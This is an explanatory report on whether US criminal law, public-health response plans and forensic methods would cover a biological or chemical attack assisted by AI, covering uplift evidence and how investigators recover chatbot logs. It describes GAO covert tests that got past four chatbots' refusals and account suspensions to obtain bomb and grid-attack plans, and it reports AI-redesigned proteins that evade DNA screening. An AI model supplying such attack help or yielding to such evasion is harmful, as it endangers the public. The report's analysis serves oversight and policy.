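# Would existing US plans for WMD and bioterrorism response cover an attack helped by AI?

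## What would make a biological or chemical attack "AI-enabled"?

A biological or chemical attack is AI-enabled if an AI model gave the attacker material help with planning, making or using the weapon. The large language models behind chatbots can explain biology and chemistry to anyone who asks, and some people who work on weapons of mass destruction worry that one of these models will help somebody carry out an attack he could not have managed without it. Before these chatbots existed, the United States already had federal crimes aimed specifically at biological and chemical weapons, dating from the 1990s, and standing plans for how health services and police respond when someone uses one. The term "AI-enabled" describes how the attacker got his know-how and has no standing in criminal law. An attacker who learned from a chatbot would face the same federal charges as one who learned from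 a textbook.

Real attacks are rare. *Suspected Intentional Use of Biologic and Toxic Agents*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports that most American "biocrimes" are hoaxes or involve a toxin, and that in early 2017 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) was responding to such incidents almost daily. The best-known exception is the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five, according to the *Health Journalism Glossary*. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist, sent them. He killed himself before prosecutors charged him, and doubts about his guilt remain. If he did send them, he used expertise from his job.

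### What the federal crimes turn on

Three offences matter most, all of them in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The broadest is section 2332a, which dates from 1994. It applies to anyone who, without lawful authority, uses a weapon of mass destruction, or threatens, attempts or conspires to use one, against people or property in the United States (given some link to interstate or foreign commerce), against an American abroad, or against federal property anywhere. The section lists four kinds of weapon of mass destruction:

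- a "destructive device", which the Code defines elsewhere;
- a weapon designed or intended to kill or seriously injure through toxic or poisonous chemicals or their precursors;
- any weapon involving a biological agent, toxin or vector (a vector being an organism or molecule that can carry the agent to a host);
- a weapon designed to release radiation at a level dangerous to human life.

Section 2332a defines a weapon of mass destruction by its type and sets no minimum number of deaths. The FBI and CDC's *Joint Criminal and Epidemiological Investigations Handbook* (2015) notes that a threat can be a crime under the section even if the person making it has no biological agent. The maximum penalty is life in prison, or death if anyone dies. The section requires no political motive, and no official has to certify one. By contrast, section 2332, which covers killing Americans abroad, allows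 a prosecution only if a senior Justice Department official certifies that the offender meant to coerce, intimidate or retaliate against a government or a civilian population.

"Bioterrorism" is a looser word, and none of the three offences uses it. The FBI's *Criminal and Epidemiological Investigation Handbook* (2011) derives its definition from section 2332a: threatening or conspiring to attack an American, or anyone inside the United States, with a weapon of mass destruction, a term that takes in biological agents, toxins and vectors. Carrying out the threat falls under the same section. (The handbook also quotes an older phrase, "disease organism", which Congress had replaced in 2002 with the wider list of agents, toxins and vectors.)

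Section 175 of the U.S. Code, from 1990, applies even before any release. It makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to knowingly develop, produce, stockpile, transfer, acquire, retain or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". That phrase includes any purpose other than protection, prevention, genuine research or another peaceful purpose. A lesser offence, with a maximum of ten years, covers knowingly possessing a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies.

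Section 229, from 1998, sets a similar rule for chemicals. A "chemical weapon" includes a toxic chemical or its precursors unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and their type and quantity fit that purpose.

The legal definitions apply no matter how the substance was made. The U.S. Code counts "bioengineered or synthesized" components of microorganisms as biological agents, and it counts toxins "whatever their origin and method of production". The U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* chapter (2011) uses almost the same words for toxic chemicals. A toxin proposed by software and built in a laboratory would therefore meet the definition just as one extracted from a plant would. A prosecutor has to prove the agent, the act and the intent. The source of the defendant's instructions may be good evidence of intent, but it is not an element of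 the crime.

Know-how does matter legally in one situation, when a second person supplied it. Section 175 covers anyone who knowingly assists "a foreign state or any organization" with a biological weapon. The chemical offence is wider, and under the U.S. Code it covers knowingly assisting "in any way, any person". According to a summary by the FBI and CDC, a separate section, 842(p), makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction, or to pass on information about making one, knowing that the recipient intends to use it for a crime. These provisions determine the helper's guilt, which depends on what the helper knew, and don't change the attacker's own crime.

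### Uplift, and how it differs from help

Much of the argument about AI and weapons is over uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with a baseline of other sources, such as books, journals and internet searches. The CDC already named "accessibility of information through the Internet" as one reason the risk of deliberate attacks had grown.

A claim of uplift from AI requires comparing how far the same person would get with and without it, but the baseline without AI is easy to overlook. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an opinion article for TIME (Hersman and Nelson, 2026), describes a 2023 demonstration in which Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, took a sealed container into the office building beside the West Wing of the White House. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if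 someone assembled them properly, and Casagrande said that a chatbot had given him the recipe. The demonstration did not show how far someone with his training would have got without the chatbot, or how far a beginner would have got with it.

Uplift is p₁ − p₀, where p₀ is the chance that a given person succeeds with other sources and p₁ is the chance when he also has the model. An attacker has to get through several stages, so a model can help a great deal with one stage and only slightly change the odds of the whole attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice has a 50% chance of getting through one stage and a 2% chance of getting through another, and that the two are independent. His overall chance is 1%. A model that made the easier stage a certainty would double that to 2%, but he would still fail at the harder stage 98 times in 100.

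Uplift also varies with the weapon. Hersman and Nelson stress that a chemical weapon involves different technical steps from a transmissible virus, so a safety test for one is a poor guide to the other. They criticize some AI companies for publishing tests on pandemic risk without detailing whether the same models could aid a chemical attack.

After an attack, material help would be easier to establish than uplift. Investigators might, at least in principle, find a log showing that the model answered a question and other evidence that the attacker acted on the answer. Uplift depends on what would have happened without the model, which nobody can observe. If an attacker received pages of correct advice that he could also have found in a library, the uplift might be close to nil, but the attack would still be AI-enabled and someone would still want to know why the model gave the advice. An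 attack would not be AI-enabled if the attacker had asked a chatbot only about something unrelated, such as his tax return, although no statute defines where the line falls.

### What a developer can see and change afterwards

A hosted chatbot runs on its provider's servers, and people reach it through a website or an app. The provider can log users' questions, connect the logs to an account and close the account. It can also change the model's safeguards (the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans meant to stop it from helping with harm) for every user at once. Companies can therefore see user activity that the authorities cannot. Hersman and Nelson list "suspicious user behavior data" among the things governments lack, while the companies lack the classified intelligence that would help them interpret it. How much of the record is left when an investigator asks for it depends on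 how long the provider keeps it.

Almost all of this disappears with an open-weight model. Anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run the model on their own computer. The developer receives no logs and has no account to close. It can remove the files from its own website and put better safeguards into the next version, but copies already downloaded keep working. In an intermediate case, a company offers somebody else's open-weight model on its own servers. That company then holds the logs, though it may have had no part in developing the model.

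Specialised biological design tools learn from biological data such as protein sequences, and they produce candidate molecules or predictions about molecules, unlike chatbots, which produce conversation. According to a Department of Homeland Security report that Axios summarised in *DHS: AI holds promises, risks for biosecurity* (2024), such models help scientists design new molecules and understand how proteins and toxins interact in the body. The report also found high failure rates and doubtful data in some of them, and predicted that accuracy would improve with further development. It is more than two years old, so its failure rates are weak evidence about today's tools.

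A design tool may run on its developer's servers or on the user's computer, where the developer may see less of how it is used. Even a complete log could be hard to interpret. People tell chatbots what they are trying to do, but a request to a design tool may contain only a sequence and a few settings. It may look the same whether it comes from a drug researcher or an attacker. Fixing a design tool may also be harder than fixing a chatbot, because it may have no built-in refusals to strengthen. The developer might have to restrict who can use it or retrain it on different data.

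### Three jobs after an attack

Two of the jobs that follow an attack are familiar: health services care for the victims and contain the harm, and investigators find the attackers. Doctors will probably be the first to notice an unannounced release, because patients with an unexplained illness are often the earliest sign. Before 2001, health officials and police commonly investigated separately. The anthrax letters led to a joint procedure, and the FBI and CDC handbook that describes it lists four shared goals: protecting the public, stopping the spread of disease, identifying those responsible and preventing future attacks. The Biological Incident Annex, the federal interagency plan for biological incidents, separates the health response from the criminal investigation.

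If an AI model helped the attacker, dealing with that model is a third job. Part of the job is tracing, which means establishing which model helped, what it supplied, who developed it and why its safeguards did not stop it from helping. The rest is remediation, which means changing, restricting or withdrawing the model to correct the weakness, and checking similar models for the same fault.

This job overlaps with the criminal investigation but is not the same. Detectives who learn of a suspect's chatbot account will want the conversations for perpetrator attribution, which means establishing who carried out the attack. The conversations may show what he planned and when. A prosecutor can use them to win a conviction even if no one investigates why the model answered.

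The handbook's account of "preventing future attacks" is too narrow to cover the model. It says police may apprehend the perpetrator, "thus preventing future releases, exposure and illness". That makes sense when the danger lies in one person and his supplies, but a hosted model has other users, and arresting one of them doesn't change the answers the rest receive. The question is whether any agency has both the duty to trace an attack to a model and the power to have the weakness corrected, or whether this third job would fall to whoever happened to take an interest.

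### A hypothetical case

Suppose that one attacker covertly releases a biological agent in two cities and kills 90 people, eighteen times as many as the anthrax letters killed. For months beforehand, he used a hosted chatbot under two accounts, then switched to an open-weight model on a laptop, and both gave him material help.

Existing criminal law covers what he did, and the charges would be the same if neither AI model had been involved. He used a weapon involving a biological agent against people in the United States, which is a crime under section 2332a, and because people died, he could be sentenced to death or life imprisonment. Section 175 covers the period when he was acquiring and keeping the agent.

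Hospitals in the two cities would be treating patients before anyone knew that the outbreaks had a common cause or who was responsible. The chatbot's provider may have months of the attacker's conversations on its servers, split between two accounts that it never connected. The open-weight model's developer has no record of his use and no way of knowing that its model was involved. Any such record is on the laptop, if investigators find it and he has not wiped it. He may also have copied answers from the chatbot to the laptop, in which case neither record alone would show which model supplied what. The chatbot is still open to other users and has the same weakness, and an arrest alone would not change that.

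## What might AI change about the attack that responders face?

Federal plans put the FBI in charge of the criminal investigation and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in charge of the public-health response, whatever tools the attacker used. This makes sense for any single release. A patient with anthrax needs the same antibiotics, and police have to find the attacker, whether the attacker learned from a chatbot or from a supervisor. AI would matter to responders if it changed how many attacks happen, which agents attackers use, or who the attackers are. That depends on uplift, meaning how much AI adds to what an attacker could otherwise do. There is now some evidence about uplift, most of it indirect.

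### A laboratory trial with beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether chatbots help beginners do real laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The participants had five tasks, and nobody taught them the techniques. Together the tasks modelled building a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one.

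The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial measured the models' abilities but not the companies' safeguards.

The team's preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed them (6.6%), as did four of the 77 who also had the models (5.2%). The measured uplift (p₁ − p₀) was minus 1.4 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero (P = 0.759).

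Nine successes are too few to show whether the models helped or hindered beginners. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with the models to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from the models cutting a beginner's chances by about three quarters to multiplying them by about two and a half. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

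Other results point to a modest benefit. In growing human cells, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap was wider, and statistically significant, among participants who attended nearly every session. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with the models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

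The models were weakest on tasks that required exact details about genetic sequences, and they often got those details wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

An attacker would face a harder task than these participants did. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did each step separately without having to combine them into one project, so the 5% figure is not a beginner's chance of producing a weapon. However, the models date from mid-2025, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate and point out that newer biology-specific systems make fewer of the errors that held participants back.

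The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which advises on US policy, describes the evidence in much stronger terms. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Commission states that controlled trials have shown that people with modest scientific backgrounds write significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they have a leading AI model. It cites no source for that sentence, so readers cannot check which trials it means. Still, the claim is compatible with the laboratory result, since writing a plan is only one stage of an attack.

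The difficulty of the practical stages is disputed. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments lean too heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people usually learn by practice rather than from instructions. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, but making an explosive is different from making a virus, so the example proves little about biology. The trial supports their argument somewhat better, because five beginners completed the core tasks without AI, and far more people succeeded at growing cells than the researchers had expected. However, if tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than people assumed, that raises p₀ as well as p₁, which makes the danger greater without making AI the cause of it.

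### What Anthropic has seen in its own models and users

Models from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 series were among those in the trial. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company had evaluated Opus 4 and found it well below the threshold at which a model could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic no longer gives that assurance for its current models, calling the evidence about them uncertain and its stronger safeguards a precaution. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries when it released Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

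Anthropic's inability to rule out the danger does not show that the danger exists, but it does make the 2025 trial less reassuring, because the trial tested models from before Anthropic became unsure. Safeguards also complicate the comparison, since a beginner may get less help from a heavily restricted model than the trial's participants got from a weaker model with no filters. Users of an open-weight model can remove or ignore the developer's protections, so the model's raw ability matters more.

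There is less evidence on chemical weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave small amounts of help towards chemical-weapon development in certain tests where they operated a computer, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). This is evidence that the safeguards failed, but it doesn't measure how much the models would add to an attacker's abilities.

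Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report includes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, refers to "several potential plots", which is stronger than Anthropic's own account, but it also reports that Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate.

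The help varied a good deal. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. The filters kept this work off Anthropic's stronger models, and the company judged that the weaker ones had mainly given clerical help with data analysis and study design. For another user, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. In the two cases involving toxins, the filters let most of the work through by design. Anthropic built them to stop beginners from reproducing known weapons with catastrophic potential, but these users were experts studying new molecules with possible medical uses.

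Anthropic banned the users. In one case it also shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator of the platform involved returned within days. A separate 30-day search for activity linked to what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most ordinary civilian science.

These cases show trained people with access to laboratories using a model to save time on research that could be turned to harm. The trial's participants were beginners, so neither set of evidence can substitute for the other. Anthropic does not regard the cases as evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat. It withheld the countries, the institutions and most of the technical details, so outsiders cannot test its judgement about how much Claude helped.

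### The government's covert tests

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, took the role of an attacker and tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), is dated 16 October and was released on 18 November. Two of the platforms produced information for building and detonating a vehicle bomb to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced information for attacking the electrical grid. Each platform took less than 12 hours. All four at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but GAO got past the safeguards each time with common techniques that it does not disclose.

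None of the tests involved a biological or chemical weapon. A vehicle bomb takes different expertise and materials, so success with one does not imply success with a pathogen. GAO did not claim to have measured how often the safeguards fail. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and gave no basis for comparing the platforms.

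Anthropic's more basic objection was that GAO had no baseline without AI and so could not measure uplift, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered any speed advantage outside the scope of its work, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Anthropic's objection is right, though the company has an interest in making it. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, and OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated these from what ChatGPT supplied.

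Experts GAO consulted confirmed that the explosives would detonate and the grid attacks would have an effect. But the plans had mistakes. One proposed an attack on a date that didn't match any scheduled event, and some responses included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers.

All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. OpenAI acknowledged that three responses fell short of its policies and said its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the prompts that had produced them. OpenAI ran that check itself, and GAO did not verify it. Google cited its usage policy and its checks before release, and SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, said it had made such content considerably harder to obtain.

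The tests are still relevant to a biological or chemical attack because they help show whether refusals alone can be relied on to keep p₁ close to p₀. In spring 2026, refusals could not be relied on to do this, at least when a patient user asked about bombs or power stations. A company might also fail to intervene in time. IBTimes UK reports that one platform suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Two other platforms removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error.

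### Which assumptions AI could strain

A response works best when attacks come one or a few at a time, doctors know the agent, the government has drugs or vaccines for it in stock, and the attacker has had training or a laboratory job that investigators can trace. AI could weaken each of these conditions, but the evidence differs for each.

The number of attacks depends on how many people try and how likely each of them is to succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people make a serious attempt in a decade and each has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance of at least one success is about 10%, and the chance of two or more is about 0.4%. If AI doubled each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one success would nearly double to about 18%, and the chance of two or more would roughly quadruple, from a very low level, to about 1.6%. Doubling the number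 of people who try would have much the same effect. These figures cover a whole decade, though, and hospitals and investigators would be stretched most by attacks in the same week.

Computer crime offers some evidence that AI lets a few people do the work of many. Anthropic found individuals attacking numerous victims in campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. The comparison with biology is weak because an attacker can copy software with almost no effort, while somebody has to make and transport the material for every biological or chemical release. The idea that AI will produce waves of simultaneous attacks is conjecture. An increase in convincing hoaxes seems more likely, because a hoax needs only words, but no evidence here shows that AI has caused such an increase.

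With an unfamiliar agent, doctors might take longer to identify the illness, laboratories might lack a test for it, and a stockpiled drug might not work. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense cites research from late 2025 in which AI tools redesigned dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening programs failed to recognise the genetic sequences. The Commission says the proteins kept their function. The research demonstrated a weakness in the screening of DNA orders, which is one means of prevention, but the Commission does not address whether existing treatments would work against a redesigned protein. Turning a sequence that passes screening into a weapon would also take much more work.

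The two toxin cases that Anthropic described show that experts already use a general chatbot, alongside specialised design tools, to work on new molecules, but not that anyone has made a new weapon this way. There is therefore some technical evidence that responders could face an AI-designed agent, and it is uncertain how well a stockpile chosen for known threats would work against one.

The laboratory trial is most relevant to the condition about traceable attackers. A search that begins with people who have the right training, as the suspect in the anthrax case had, can miss an attacker who taught himself. In the trial, AI did not produce a statistically significant increase in the share of beginners who completed the core tasks. But a few beginners completed them without AI, in a laboratory that someone else had equipped. Investigators therefore already have reason not to treat formal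 training as essential, regardless of what chatbots can do.

Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and sequencing, and more automated laboratories are making capabilities once confined to state programmes available to new actors. If they are right, AI would be only part of the reason that an attacker lacked a traceable background. Such an attacker would still have to obtain equipment and materials, which can leave purchase records. The trial did not test that stage because the researchers provided everything.

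Planning for all these strains at once would also be a mistake. With the models that researchers have studied, the people most likely to produce an unfamiliar agent are experts, who tend to have the training and institutional ties that investigators look for. An untraceable attacker would more likely be a beginner, who would probably attempt a known agent, for which doctors are better prepared. For an untrained person to produce a new agent, a model would have to take them past the point that most specialists reach, including in the practical work. The 2025 trial did not come close to showing this, though it cannot rule it out for later models.

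### How much capacity the response has to spare

A modest rise in the number or difficulty of attacks matters less if the response system has plenty of capacity. Two reports from the summer of 2026 are relevant here, but it is easy to read too much into both.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wrote in July that the United States had "woefully underinvested" in evaluating AI models for biological risk. Its short paper on AI does not assess whether HHS or the CDC has enough people or money to respond to an attack, but it describes human, animal and plant health data systems as fragmented. That matters for an unannounced release if the first cases turn up in different places. The Commission also wants the country to have datasets, testing facilities and experts ready before a crisis.

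Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, writing in August, look at the wider system. They assume that prevention will sometimes fail, and they point to failures in biological monitoring that the COVID-19 pandemic exposed. Their proposals for detection include a nationwide monitoring system with legal requirements for coverage and speed, a dedicated biosecurity team at HHS, and a trust fund that would release emergency money automatically. For the response, they propose reforms to surge capacity, crisis decision-making, the development of treatments and vaccines, and clinical trials. They want a "warm start", in which the institutions and supplies for an emergency are already partly in operation when it begins.

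This list suggests that present readiness is poor, since people do not usually propose to build what they think already exists. But most of it would be just as useful in a natural pandemic. Slow detection and a shortage of surge capacity would hamper the response to an AI-enabled attack for the same reasons as in any other large outbreak. In the hypothetical two-city attack, recognizing sooner that the outbreaks were connected could save lives even if nobody ever learned that the attacker had used a chatbot.

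AI might also help responders. The Commission expects it to detect unusual disease patterns and speed up the design of treatments, among other uses. These uses are reasons to invest, but a health department cannot yet rely on them during an attack. Whether AI makes responders' work harder overall will depend partly on how quickly that investment happens.

One proposed improvement applies more directly to unfamiliar agents. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity ran a research programme called Finding Engineering-Linked Indicators (FELIX) to detect signs that somebody had engineered an organism, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want to turn it into a standing operation. That could help officials decide early whether an outbreak was natural. FELIX would be much less useful for identifying an AI model's part in the attack, because a chatbot that had only explained a known technique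 would leave no mark of its own in the organism's genes.

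## Would investigators find out that an AI model was used?

Investigators would probably find out if they identified a suspect while his devices or chat records still existed, since most of the proof would come from phones, laptops and company servers. If they never identified him, they probably would not find out, because analyzing the agent he released is unlikely to show where he got his advice.

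### What the agent can reveal

In a biological attack, the FBI would send samples to the National Bioforensic Analysis Center, a Department of Homeland Security laboratory in Maryland. The Center opened in 2004, and its first samples came from the anthrax case. The *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), puts the Center's forensic work under the FBI's direction. Analysts there look for a "biological fingerprint" that could help identify the perpetrators and try to determine the "origin and method of attack". For fiscal year 2026, congressional negotiators agreed on up to $21.84 million for the FBI's role at the Center, according to *Budget Brief*, a summary of federal spending.

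The Center works on biological material and the evidence that comes with it, so "method of attack" probably doesn't include a chatbot's advice, though the phrase sounds broad enough to. The National Institute of Justice says this kind of forensics aims to identify the agent, determine where the sample came from and link it to the perpetrators. Scientists can compare an organism's genes with reference samples and look for signs that somebody altered them. They usually cannot tell where that person learned the procedure, because a known procedure gives the same product whoever explained it.

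A chatbot's mistakes might give investigators more evidence. In the 2025 laboratory trial with beginners, chatbots often got the exact details of genetic sequences wrong. If an attacker's organism contained a distinctive error that also appeared in a chat log, the match would be good evidence that he had used the chatbot's answer. Investigators would need the log, because the error alone could have come from another source. An unusual molecule might likewise suggest that somebody had used a specialised design tool, but it wouldn't show which one.

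Even the conventional questions can be hard to answer. GAO's *Bioforensics* (2017) reported that Homeland Security and the FBI had identified several gaps in their own abilities, including that they could not characterise novel and engineered agents. Homeland Security expected to complete some improvements in about 2025, so the gaps may have narrowed.

Poor samples are a separate problem. In 2026, investigators sent the Center more than 1,000 samples from a suspected illegal laboratory in a Las Vegas home, according to Lawfare, and the FBI announced in March that many had degraded badly in improper storage. KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab* reports that the FBI did identify some, including influenza samples and components of medical tests and vaccines. Investigators cannot tell from such results how someone learned to use the materials.

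### The anthrax investigation

The investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters relied heavily on this kind of science and took about nine years, by GAO's count. The Justice Department's 2010 closing summary lists more than 10,000 interviews and 80 searches. The government also agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million with Steven Hatfill, a scientist officials had publicly called a "person of interest" and later cleared.

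Geneticists compared the spores in the 2001 anthrax letters with laboratory samples of the same strain. The FBI concluded that the spores derived from a flask in the care of Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist. Other people had access to the flask, so the genetics could not single him out, and investigators also relied on evidence such as his late hours in the laboratory and his emails. The National Research Council reviewed the science at the FBI's request and found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax had come from. Ivins died before any trial, so no court tested the FBI's case.

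The genetic work helped because a limited number of laboratories held that strain, so the FBI had a list of places and people to check. A self-taught attacker might not be on such a list. The delay would also matter more today, because a company may delete an AI conversation within weeks, while a flask can stay in a laboratory for years.

### How police obtain the conversations

Investigators would probably start with the suspect's own phone or laptop, which may hold a chatbot app, saved conversations, browser history or the email address behind an account. If the devices come from a contaminated house, the FBI could use its Hazardous Evidence Analysis Team, whose members can carry out both cyber and traditional forensics inside containment facilities, according to FEMA's annex. Contamination would slow the examination but need not prevent it, though strong encryption might keep investigators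 from reading the data.

The other source is the provider. The Stored Communications Act, a federal law of 1986, governs how police get customers' records from companies that carry, store or process data for the public. Congress wrote it with email and rented computing in mind, and lawyers could argue over how its categories apply to chatbots. If it did not apply, police could still seek an ordinary search warrant. If it does, they have four tools:

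- A preservation request obliges the provider to keep the records it already has for 90 days, and police can renew it for another 90. No judge has to approve it, but it does not give police the records.
- A subpoena gets basic account details, such as the customer's name, connection times, network addresses and means of payment.
- A court order gets further records about the account, though not the conversations, if police present specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation.
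- A warrant gets the conversations themselves. A judge must first find probable cause.

The Act's wording would let police obtain some older content without a warrant, but a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of emails. OpenAI's published policy is to require one for conversations. The Act lets a company hand over records voluntarily in an emergency that threatens life.

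A warrant cannot recover chats that the provider has already erased. In 2025, OpenAI said it kept saved conversations until the user deleted them and then erased them within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. Suppose an attacker deletes his chats on the day of the release, the first patients fall ill a week later, and police identify him on day 45. Unless one of the exceptions applied, the provider would have erased the chats by day 30, and only his devices might still hold a copy. Some business customers also have agreements under which the provider keeps no conversations.

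AI companies may keep conversations longer if their safety systems flag them. Anthropic's policy in 2025 allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years. This helps investigators if the safeguards detected the danger but failed to stop it. A conversation that the safeguards missed would not be kept longer, although it might be the most useful one for finding out what went wrong.

### Cases in which police found chatbot use

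Police have recovered evidence of chatbot use after several violent attacks, none of them biological or chemical. On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an Army Green Beret, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Within a week, police announced that he had used ChatGPT. They had reviewed his ChatGPT searches and were still examining his laptop, phone and watch, according to Fortune (2025). CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that he had looked into how much explosive he would need and how to buy a phone without identifying himself.

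The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called it the first US case he knew of in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a device. He said his department was sharing information with other agencies, according to The Nightly's *Tesla Cybertruck bomber reportedly used generative AI including ChatGPT*. But apparently nobody opened an investigation of ChatGPT or its safeguards.

Florida prosecutors have gathered ChatGPT messages as evidence in the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, in which a gunman killed two people and wounded six. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, was a student there. OpenAI said that after the shooting it identified an account connected to the suspect and told police about it, according to Bond (2026), in *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT*. Orlando Weekly describes more than 13,000 messages, going back to March 2024. On the day of the shooting,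 Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, according to The New York Times' *Criminal inquiry into ChatGPT after claims chatbot advised university shooter suspect*.

A year after the shooting, prosecutors' review of the logs led Florida to open a criminal investigation of OpenAI (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). The state subpoenaed the company's policies and training materials on threats to harm others, and its policies on reporting crimes (Fortune, 2026). It widened the investigation that same month after learning that the main suspect in the killing of two University of South Florida doctoral students had also used ChatGPT. By September, Attorney General James Uthmeier was asking what executives had known and how they had designed the product (WLRN, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations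 with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, 2026).

These questions concern the model's developer as well as the suspect, but the state is asking them in order to decide whether OpenAI broke the law. Company policies would show what OpenAI told its staff to do, but not why ChatGPT gave a particular answer.

A defence lawyer could press for evidence about a chatbot that police had no need to collect. Phoenix Ikner is accused of a shooting at Florida State University, and in October 2026 his lawyers asked the state to disclose what it had learned from its investigations of OpenAI. The request included anything favourable to him on guilt or penalty, according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*. His trial is due to begin in June 2027, and prosecutors plan to seek the death penalty.

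In at least one case abroad, an attacker's use of a chatbot became known. In May 2025, a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three classmates after spending months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. The article does not explain how the chatbot use became known or whether investigators examined the model.

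In Las Vegas and at Florida State, police knew whom to investigate within days and could look for his devices and accounts. After an unannounced biological release, they might have no suspect whose devices and accounts they could look for. The known cases are also a biased sample because they exclude any attack in which investigators missed the use of a chatbot.

### Where the trail ends

If the attacker ran an open-weight model offline, investigators would have to find the computer. It might hold the model's files and, depending on the software, saved conversations. The files alone would show that the suspect had the model but not what he asked it. If he had destroyed the computer, the only trace might be a website's download record, and many innocent people download the same models.

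The provider of a hosted model can identify an account more easily than it can identify the person using it. Several people may share an account, or a user may open one under a false name. Connection and payment records can help, but police still have to show who was typing. One person may also have several accounts, as the attacker in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, did when she opened a second one after OpenAI banned her.

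The provider may be abroad. Under a 2018 law, a company within reach of American courts must produce data it controls even if it stores the data in another country. If a foreign company is outside the courts' reach, investigators would have to ask its government for help, which can take months, and the government might refuse. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval.

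If police have no suspect, they do not know whose account to ask about. They could try to make an AI provider search every user's conversations for the name of the agent used in the attack. Warrants have already required Google to identify everyone who searched for a particular phrase. Colorado's Supreme Court let prosecutors use the results of one in 2023, but such warrants are contested because they involve searching the records of people nobody suspects. Searching a chatbot's logs for the name of a well-known pathogen would also turn up students, doctors and novelists. Police could narrow the search to the months before the release, but this would help only if they knew roughly when the release happened and the provider still had the records.

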